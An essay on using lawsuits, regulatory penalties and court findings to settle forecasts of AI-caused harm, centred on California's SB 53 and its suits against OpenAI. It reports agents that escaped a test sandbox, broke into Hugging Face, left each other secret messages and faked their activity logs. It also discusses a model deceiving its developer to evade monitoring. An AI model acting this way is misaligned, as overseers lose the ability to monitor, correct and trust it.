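# Using lawsuits, penalties and court findings to decide whether AI caused serious harm

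## How a legal outcome can settle a forecast

People who forecast AI disasters estimate how likely an AI system is to do serious harm by some date. To make an estimate checkable, they attach it to a forecasting question, which has written rules that determine which later event makes the answer yes or no. That event is called the resolution event, and the decision under those rules that the question has come out yes, no or void is called its resolution. For AI disasters, the resolution event could be a legal outcome, such as a penalty that a state attorney general wins from a developer, a verdict in a civil suit, or a judge's finding under one of the new AI safety laws.

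### What a forecasting question needs

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract because they are the terms on which forecasters agree to be scored. The criteria include a deadline, such as "before January 1, 2040", and must also cover cases in which neither yes nor no is a fair answer. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's rules do not fit them.

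The written terms of a forecast question decide how it is settled, even when they differ from the everyday meaning of its headline. In January 2026 US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Polymarket ruled that the raid did not count, a decision one trader called "plainly absurd". Quartz reported that Polymarket based the ruling on its contract, which required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

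A question such as "Will AI cause a critical harm before 2030?" can lead to worse disputes. Critical harm here means harm on the scale specified in AI safety bills, typically dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage. Suppose that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, break into the networks of several hospitals and shut them down for days. Ambulances turn back, surgeons cancel operations, and the press reports 60 deaths. People could still disagree about whether AI caused those deaths. Some of the patients were gravely ill and might have died anyway, and the hospitals may have neglected their own defences. A criminal may have directed the agents to attack, or the agents may have gone far beyond a harmless task that a customer had given them.

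Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant could tell definitively that the criteria had been met, a test that goes back to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The platform gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question the clairvoyant would struggle to answer. The clairvoyant would also struggle with the hospital question until someone defined "cause".

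Whoever resolves the question needs a definition and must also find out what happened in those hospitals. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so someone else has to investigate, and it helps to name them in advance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

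Some forecasting questions about AI disasters already rely on official bodies. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* resolves yes only if a government, regulator, court, accident investigator or major international organisation publicly reports that a deployed AI system was a primary cause, or if credible news coverage describes such a finding. It resolves no if nobody has documented such a case by the deadline. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* explains "cause" in terms of who is "legally (or morally) at fault". Legal and moral fault often differ, and only legal fault has an institution whose job is to decide it.

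Courts are attractive arbiters partly because they can compel a developer to hand over internal records, which no forecaster can do. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a guide from the federal judiciary, describes other safeguards. Witnesses answer under oath, and a judge applies rules of evidence to decide what the jury may hear. Lawyers can object when a question invites a witness to go beyond personal knowledge, and a court reporter records the proceedings. Each side also has a strong incentive to look for weak points in the other's account. The result is dated, and according to U.S. Courts, the public can read virtually all filings in federal civil cases, except sealed ones, through an online system called PACER.

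Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a named body does from questions about what is true, for which a source is only an acceptable approximation. For example, a court's docket will show whether a jury has held an AI developer liable by 2030. But a forecaster who uses a jury's verdict to judge whether AI killed 60 people is relying on an approximation, and needs to know at what point in a lawsuit, if any, someone decides that question.

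### The path of a civil case

In a civil case, a plaintiff asks a court for money or an order against a defendant. The most important distinction for a forecaster is between an allegation, a factual claim that a party makes, and a finding, a fact that a judge or jury has decided after hearing evidence.

Public authorities usually investigate before they bring a case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, August 2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident. California went further and served a subpoena, a formal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena shows that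 an office has questions, but at this stage nobody has decided anything about the facts.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. California filed its complaint on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over its agents to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company does not dispute that its models got past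 their isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, which it had reported itself in August, but the state's other claims are so far only one side's account.

Florida's suit against the same company, OpenAI, shows how little a complaint can rest on. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office claims "personal knowledge" only of OpenAI's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks it is true but does not know it at first hand. This includes the charge that OpenAI's careless release of ChatGPT aided mass shooters. A plaintiff can file such a charge without a judge weighing it first.

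The defendant may then answer, or may first move to dismiss. A motion to dismiss can attack the court's jurisdiction, how the plaintiff delivered the papers, the plaintiff's standing to sue, or the legal basis of the claim. The last of these grounds misleads newspaper readers most. Under the federal test, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the complaint must state a plausible claim. The *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement* states that in applying this test, "we must take all of the factual allegations in the complaint as true". California's state courts use a similar procedure, the demurrer, and also assume the pleaded facts are true. If the families in the hospital case survived such a motion, the headline might read "Judge lets suit over 60 AI deaths proceed", even though no court had found that any of those deaths occurred. A dismissal would not show that the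 deaths never happened either, because the judge might have ruled only that the law gives these plaintiffs no remedy.

Next comes discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath in depositions. In the hospital case, at least the lawyers would see the developer's logs of what its agents did. Outsiders may see little of this evidence. According to U.S. Courts, journalists have no right to attend depositions, and the evidence the parties exchange is not part of the trial record. Discovery may turn up the best evidence anyone will ever have, but no one rules on that evidence during discovery.

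Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge may grant it on all or part of a case if no dispute of fact requires a trial and the law clearly favours one side. This is the first step at which a court may treat facts as settled, because nobody has produced enough evidence to contest them. For example, a judge might accept as undisputed that the agents ran on the developer's model, but leave the cause of the deaths for trial. Denying the motion means only that at least part of the dispute still needs a trial.

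The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, either through a ruling of this kind or through a settlement, which often leaves the facts undecided. At trial, the plaintiff presents witnesses first. The defendant can then ask for a directed verdict by arguing that the plaintiff has failed to prove an essential element of the claim. If the judge does not grant one, the case goes to the jury. A federal jury has six to twelve members and must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. In California's state courts, nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict.

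The verdict is the first decision on contested facts, and it can be very brief. Jurors generally decide whether the defendant is responsible for harming the plaintiff and how much it must pay. If the verdict form records only a yes and a sum of money, readers may not be able to tell which of several theories persuaded the jurors. A federal judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact, so such a trial gives a forecaster far more information.

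The court then enters judgment, its formal order on who wins and what follows. According to a U.S. Department of Justice leaflet, the loser can ask the trial court to vacate or correct the decision and, if that fails, appeal. Appeal judges hear no witnesses and review the record for legal errors. They seldom disturb facts that a jury found on proper evidence, but a wrong jury instruction can undo a verdict and send the case back for a new trial. A finding is therefore secure only once there is a final judgment, meaning here one that no party can still appeal.

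### Who brings the case, and how much proof it takes

Three kinds of legal case could follow the attack on the hospitals. Relatives of the dead or the hospitals could bring a private suit for compensation. A state attorney general could bring an enforcement action on the public's behalf, seeking penalties and orders that change how the company operates. Prosecutors could bring a criminal case, most likely against whoever launched the attack. To convict that person of breaking into a computer system, prosecutors would have to prove the break-in, but they might not have to prove how much of the work an AI system did.

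Private suits and civil enforcement actions usually use the lowest standard of proof, preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence falls between the two, and LawShelf, a legal education site, describes it as the standard for a minority of civil matters. California requires it before a jury may award punitive damages. The choice of standard can have serious consequences, as the Supreme Court case Addington v. Texas shows. A Texas jury had committed a man to a mental hospital indefinitely on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and his lawyers appealed because they had wanted the criminal standard.

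Courts attach no official numbers to the two higher standards, but jurors who thought it 70% likely that the attack killed the patients should find for the families in a civil case and acquit in a criminal one. On the same evidence, a forecasting question that required a conviction would resolve no, while one that required only a civil finding of liability would resolve yes. Metaculus warns in general terms that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve no.

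Even under the lowest standard of proof, a defendant's victory is weak evidence that nothing happened. A Nebraska Supreme Court guide to civil trials explains that the plaintiff must persuade the judge or jury. Jurors who see a 45% chance that the harm occurred must find for the defendant, though a forecaster with the same estimate would not dismiss the harm. The defendant can also win by defeating just one element of the claim. The families might have to show that the developer's system carried out the attack, that the attack caused the deaths, and that the developer had been careless, and they would lose if they proved everything except carelessness.

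A plaintiff can also win when the claim as a whole is probably false. Judges usually tell jurors to apply the standard of proof to each element separately. If each of those three points is 70% likely and they are independent, the families win, although the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Philosophers of law call this the conjunction problem. The elements of a claim tend to be true or false together, so the chance that all of them are true is usually higher than this calculation gives, but a verdict for the plaintiff still leaves real doubt.

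### The court's question and the forecaster's

A court decides the legal questions that the parties put to it. In California's case against OpenAI, those questions are whether the company engaged in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and whether it created a public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the business practices law, along with court orders and the surrender of profits. California could win everything it asks for without a judge finding that anyone was hurt.

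A developer can also avoid liability even when its AI caused serious harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of how careful they were. Plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A jury in the hospital case could accept that AI agents killed all 60 patients and still clear the developer because the company had taken reasonable precautions. Responsibility may also fall on a different company, such as the one that customised and deployed the agents.

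Liability also doesn't require an explanation of what happened inside the system. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone, without access to the underlying data. This helps injured plaintiffs, but it is less useful for resolving a forecasting question whose rules distinguish an AI system that malfunctioned from one that did what a criminal told it to do.

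A court case may also leave open how many people died. If the press reports 60 deaths and one family sues for wrongful death, the jury considers one death, and a verdict for the family doesn't confirm the other 59. A judge has little reason to count the deaths unless the law behind the case makes the number matter.

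## What AI safety laws ask a court to decide

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. A company can break most of these duties without hurting anyone, so a judgment under the law usually would not show whether AI had caused a catastrophe, even though the law defines catastrophe by a number of victims and a sum in dollars.

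### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law would not cover an equally capable model trained with less computing, no matter how much damage it did.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it evades the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful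 human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. "Materially contribute" is easier to prove than sole causation, which helps when some of the victims were already gravely ill. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

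A second definition determines what developers must report. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
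- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the item on catastrophic risk involves harm on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion. Stolen weights or loss of control count if one person is injured, and deception counts even without a victim.

California's legislature narrowed this list while it debated the bill. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft in which stolen weights were reportable whether or not anyone got hurt, and loss of control counted even if it damaged only property. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting some categories to incidents that "actually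 result in harm".

The narrowing has mixed effects for forecasters. A judgment that a company concealed a theft of model weights would now imply that somebody was hurt. But if an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million of a bank's data without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also used the kind of deception the law lists. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53.

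### What the attorney general can sue over

Section 22757.15, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), sets the penalties. They apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no penalty under this section.

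A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the families in the hospital case could not.

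The list does not include causing harm. A developer whose model killed a thousand people would owe nothing under this section if it had published its plans, followed them, described them honestly and reported the deaths on time. It could still owe a great deal under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. California's attorney general can use those laws too, and did so against OpenAI in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose caption does not cite SB 53.

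Lawmakers designed SB 53 this way on purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Given that aim, it makes sense to penalise a developer for withholding information from the government, whether or not a disaster follows.

The attorney general must first learn of a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Outsiders will see little of what developers report, because incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must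 produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but in anonymised and aggregated form. A forecaster may therefore learn that developers reported several critical safety incidents, but not which developers reported them or what happened.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities, and that part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so that it includes a theft of weights that damages only property. An employee who sues over retaliation doesn't have to prove that an incident took place. They only need to have had reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclosed revealed a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A verdict for a whistleblower is therefore weak evidence of harm.

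### The hospital attack under SB 53

Suppose the attorney general sues the developer whose agents shut down the hospitals, and alleges all four kinds of violation.

The claim about missing documents would be the easiest to try, because a judge could decide it by reading the developer's documents, without medical testimony. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how it secures its model weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

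The claim about false statements might concern an announcement by the developer that its agents could not reach outside networks without a human's approval. The state would have to show that this was materially false or misleading. Under SB 53, the developer could defend itself by arguing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. The break-in would be strong evidence against the developer, but the deaths would add little. They would matter more if the developer had announced after the attack that no patient had been harmed. If the judge treated that denial as a statement about catastrophic risk, the court would have to decide whether it was true.

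A developer can violate its own framework long before anyone gets hurt. If it had promised to monitor its agents at all hours, leaving them unmonitored for a weekend would be a violation. Whether a violation can be proved depends heavily on how the promise is worded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires the company to follow, commits it to evaluating models before release. But whether a model has crossed a danger threshold depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Even after a disaster, it would be difficult to prove that a company had failed to make such a judgment.

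The claim about unreported incidents is different, because the state must prove that a reportable incident happened. How hard that is to prove depends on who was directing the agents.

If a criminal chose the hospitals and supervised the agents step by step, the attack had meaningful human oversight and falls outside the cyberattack part of the definition. The state could argue that the agents evaded the developer's control by ignoring its safeguards, but SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and the developer would answer that its model did exactly what a user told it to do. If the judge agreed, the developer would not have had to report an attack that killed 60 people. The criminal's supervision would not have mattered under the July draft, which covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". But that draft also required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over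 $1 billion in damage, so an attack with 60 deaths and few serious injuries would probably still have fallen short.

If the agents had instead gone far beyond a harmless task, the state's case would be much easier, because loss of control that causes even one death is reportable. The attorney general could pick the patient with the clearest medical records and prove that death without litigating the other 59. The judgment would establish that AI had killed someone, which falls far short of critical harm.

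To prove harm from a catastrophic risk, the state would have to show that more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries in one incident. The developer could contest the cause of each death and argue that attacks on several hospitals were separate incidents, each below the threshold. The July draft would have made that second argument harder, because it counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". An attorney general who can win by proving one death has little reason to bring the harder case.

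The developer could also defend itself on timing. It must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer could accept that the patients died but argue that it did not yet know its agents were involved. A judge who believed this could clear the developer without deciding what killed the patients.

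A developer that discovers the deaths and reports them the next day has complied with the law, so no court will rule that it failed to report. This route can produce a finding of harm only when a company has not reported as required. For forecasters, this means that the route's detection rate, the chance that a harm which did occur leads to a qualifying legal outcome before the deadline, is lowest for the most candid developers.

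The court might also consider harm when it sets the penalty. The attorney general might argue that hiding 60 deaths is a graver violation than hiding one broken arm, and the judge might then decide how many people died. But SB 53 refers to the severity of the violation, not of the harm, and lists no factors for judging it. A judge could impose the full $1 million because executives had lied to investigators, without addressing the number of victims. A large total penalty would not show that the court had found serious harm either, because the cap applies to each violation and the law does not define how to count violations. A forecaster would need to read the judge's reasons, if the judge gave any, as well as the amount.

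### Violations without harm

A court could also find a violation when no harm had occurred. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and neither accusation depends on anyone having been hurt.

The earlier one concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying dangerous abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety document published with the model, said the company was treating the model as high-risk without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards for such a model against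 behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. Using tests and internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it acknowledged that its tests were approximate and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

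A court hearing this dispute would have to interpret OpenAI's document and perhaps decide how autonomous the model was. It could rule for the state and impose a penalty without hearing about any victim. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's September complaint is about OpenAI's safety documentation. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has numbered risk tiers for its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework includes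 no assessment of loss of control, one of the four risks the newer framework covers.

OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. The newer document gives OpenAI some basis for arguing that it complied, because it commits the company to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers internally, it might have broken the law by leaving them out of what it published. If it never assigned them, the state could argue that it had failed to follow its own framework.

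This complaint concerns a serious matter, since OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that July. But the violation, if there was one, was the missing assessment, and it would be the same if no agent had escaped.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an AI catastrophe will lead to the first SB 53 judgment before 2030, and a 27% chance that a harmless violation will. If the forecaster learns only that there has been a judgment by then, the chance that it concerns a catastrophe is 10%.

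### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. *The new frontier*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the amended law as closely aligned with California's. One difference is that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

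The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, regardless of how much harm they caused. A company might therefore receive a $3 million penalty for publishing an incomplete document a second time.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes as based on the New York and California laws and as the first to require third-party audits. SB 53 also included independent audits until lawmakers removed them. Audits could lead to more penalties for harmless violations, because an auditor may notice that a developer has departed from its safety plan even when nothing went wrong. They could also reveal an incident that a company had concealed.

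Other states may copy this model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks. It also reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the law could lose force before a forecasting question that depends on it is resolved.

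### Bills that would have tied a ruling to harm

SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's June 2024 draft. In that draft, "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. The attack on the hospitals would fit that definition better than SB 53's, although the draft set no minimum number for "mass casualties".

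The June draft allowed courts to award damages or order a developer to shut a model down only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill set a similar condition for its main penalty, which the attorney general could seek only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or that created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been above $10 million.

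A judgment under SB 1047 would have been more useful to a forecaster than one under SB 53, because the court would often have had to connect the violation to an injury. It still would not have been conclusive, because an imminent risk or harm to one person would have been enough for a judgment, and someone would have had to check which the judge had found.

By contrast, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois enacted a different bill on frontier models, SB 315, in mid-2026.

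A shield like this would reverse the usual incentives in court. In the hospital case, the developer would benefit from a higher count of victims, because 60 deaths and few serious injuries would fall below the threshold and leave it unprotected. It would probably not have to prove the count, because it could ask the judge to assume that the families' allegations were true and dismiss the case on that basis. The worst disasters would then be the least likely to reach a jury, and a forecaster who relied on verdicts would wrongly record them as not having happened.

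### Fines under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the European Commission imposes the fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. A question that requires a court's finding might therefore miss a fine that the company pays without challenging it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider breaches its duties under the AI Act, withholds documents, refuses access to a model or ignores an order to fix a problem. None of these grounds requires proof that somebody suffered harm. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, far above anything in the American laws.

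As in California, the question of harm arises through a duty to report serious incidents, which applies to providers of the most capable models. These incidents include events that lead "directly or indirectly" to one person's death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deaths in the hospitals would easily qualify, even if a criminal had directed the attack. But because a single death is enough, a fine for failing to report an incident would not show that dozens of people had died.

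The definition may also miss serious events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that it was written for AI systems, the finished products, and fits the underlying models poorly. An incident without physical damage might not be reportable. The Commission's guidelines are meant to fill this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. If that interpretation holds, a company could be fined for failing to report a breach that injured nobody.

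The table compares what a penalty or ruling under each law or bill would establish.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Would a judgment imply that harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: documents, false statements, own framework | A missing or incomplete document, a misleading statement or a broken commitment | No, except perhaps where the false statement was a denial of harm |
| California SB 53: unreported incident | Failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | Usually, but one injury can be enough, and deception by a model requires none |
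| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Breach of similar duties, with a higher maximum for repeat violations | Not unless the case concerns an unreported incident that involved harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Breach of similar duties, plus third-party audits | Not unless the case concerns an unreported incident that involved harm |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | For the main penalty, a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety | Often, but an imminent risk would have been enough |
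| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | None; a defence for developers against claims over critical harms | No; a judge could dismiss the case by assuming the harm without finding it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of a provider's duties, or failure to cooperate with the Commission | Not unless the fine is for an unreported incident that involved harm |

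## What the first state lawsuits against AI developers could establish

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and broke into it over roughly two and a half days. They obtained confidential data, including login credentials for live systems, but nobody was physically injured.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own agents were behind it. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

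*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required the break-in to be reported. Because nobody was hurt, only the law's category for deceptive models could apply, and the break-in may not have met all of that category's conditions.

The evidence of deception has grown since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local's account of the reports published in late August describes agents leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. SB 53 exempts tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold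 and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, since OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. They consider the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

Snow's statement does not bind a judge, but it shows how a forecasting question tied to SB 53 can miss an event. If a forecaster had asked in June whether California would, by the end of August, treat an AI-run cyberattack as a critical safety incident, the question would probably have resolved no, even though the attack happened and the developer admitted it.

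Other officials turned to broader laws. In August, the state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and by 6 September the press had reported California's investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting, adds that Attorney General Rob Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its corporate restructuring the year before. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A suit to enforce it would have concerned the committee's work more than the damage at Hugging Face. Bonta instead brought two much older kinds of claim when he sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

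### California's unfair competition claim

The case, People v. OpenAI, is in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The state can win by proving any one of the three.

A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that anyone believed a misleading statement or lost money because of it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims the company instead deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A judge would decide this claim by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. The attack is good evidence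 that OpenAI did not do what it promised, but the state could win the same ruling even if the escaped agents had attacked nobody.

One of several tests California courts have used for unfair practices weighs the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it, so a judge who applied it might discuss how much damage the agents caused. But the judge could give more weight to possible future attacks, and a finding about those would be about risk.

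A plaintiff proves that a practice is unlawful by borrowing a violation of some other law. California could borrow a violation of SB 53, but it is unclear whether it does. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, and the opening paragraphs of the complaint do not mention SB 53. They allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles one of SB 53's violations, a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. If the state did borrow SB 53, it would do better to argue that OpenAI failed to follow its framework than that it failed to report the attack, because the company could answer the reporting claim by quoting Snow.

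A judge could find a violation of SB 53 but impose penalties only under the Unfair Competition Law. A forecasting question on whether a court will find a violation of SB 53 would then resolve yes, while one on whether a developer will pay an SB 53 penalty would resolve no.

As under SB 53, the size of the penalty would be a poor measure of the harm, because the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each misleading communication and did not need to count injured patients. If a judge decided that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its testing, and counted each person as one violation, the maximum penalty at $2,500 per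 violation would be $2.5 billion, even if no one had been injured.

In setting the penalty, the judge must consider factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much money the company has. Damage to Hugging Face could come up when the judge considers seriousness, and it would then appear in the judge's reasons. There should be written reasons because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in such cases, even when the state seeks penalties, and either side can ask the judge to explain the decision in writing.

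### California's public nuisance claim

The second claim is that OpenAI's way of developing AI is a public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have created or helped create it.

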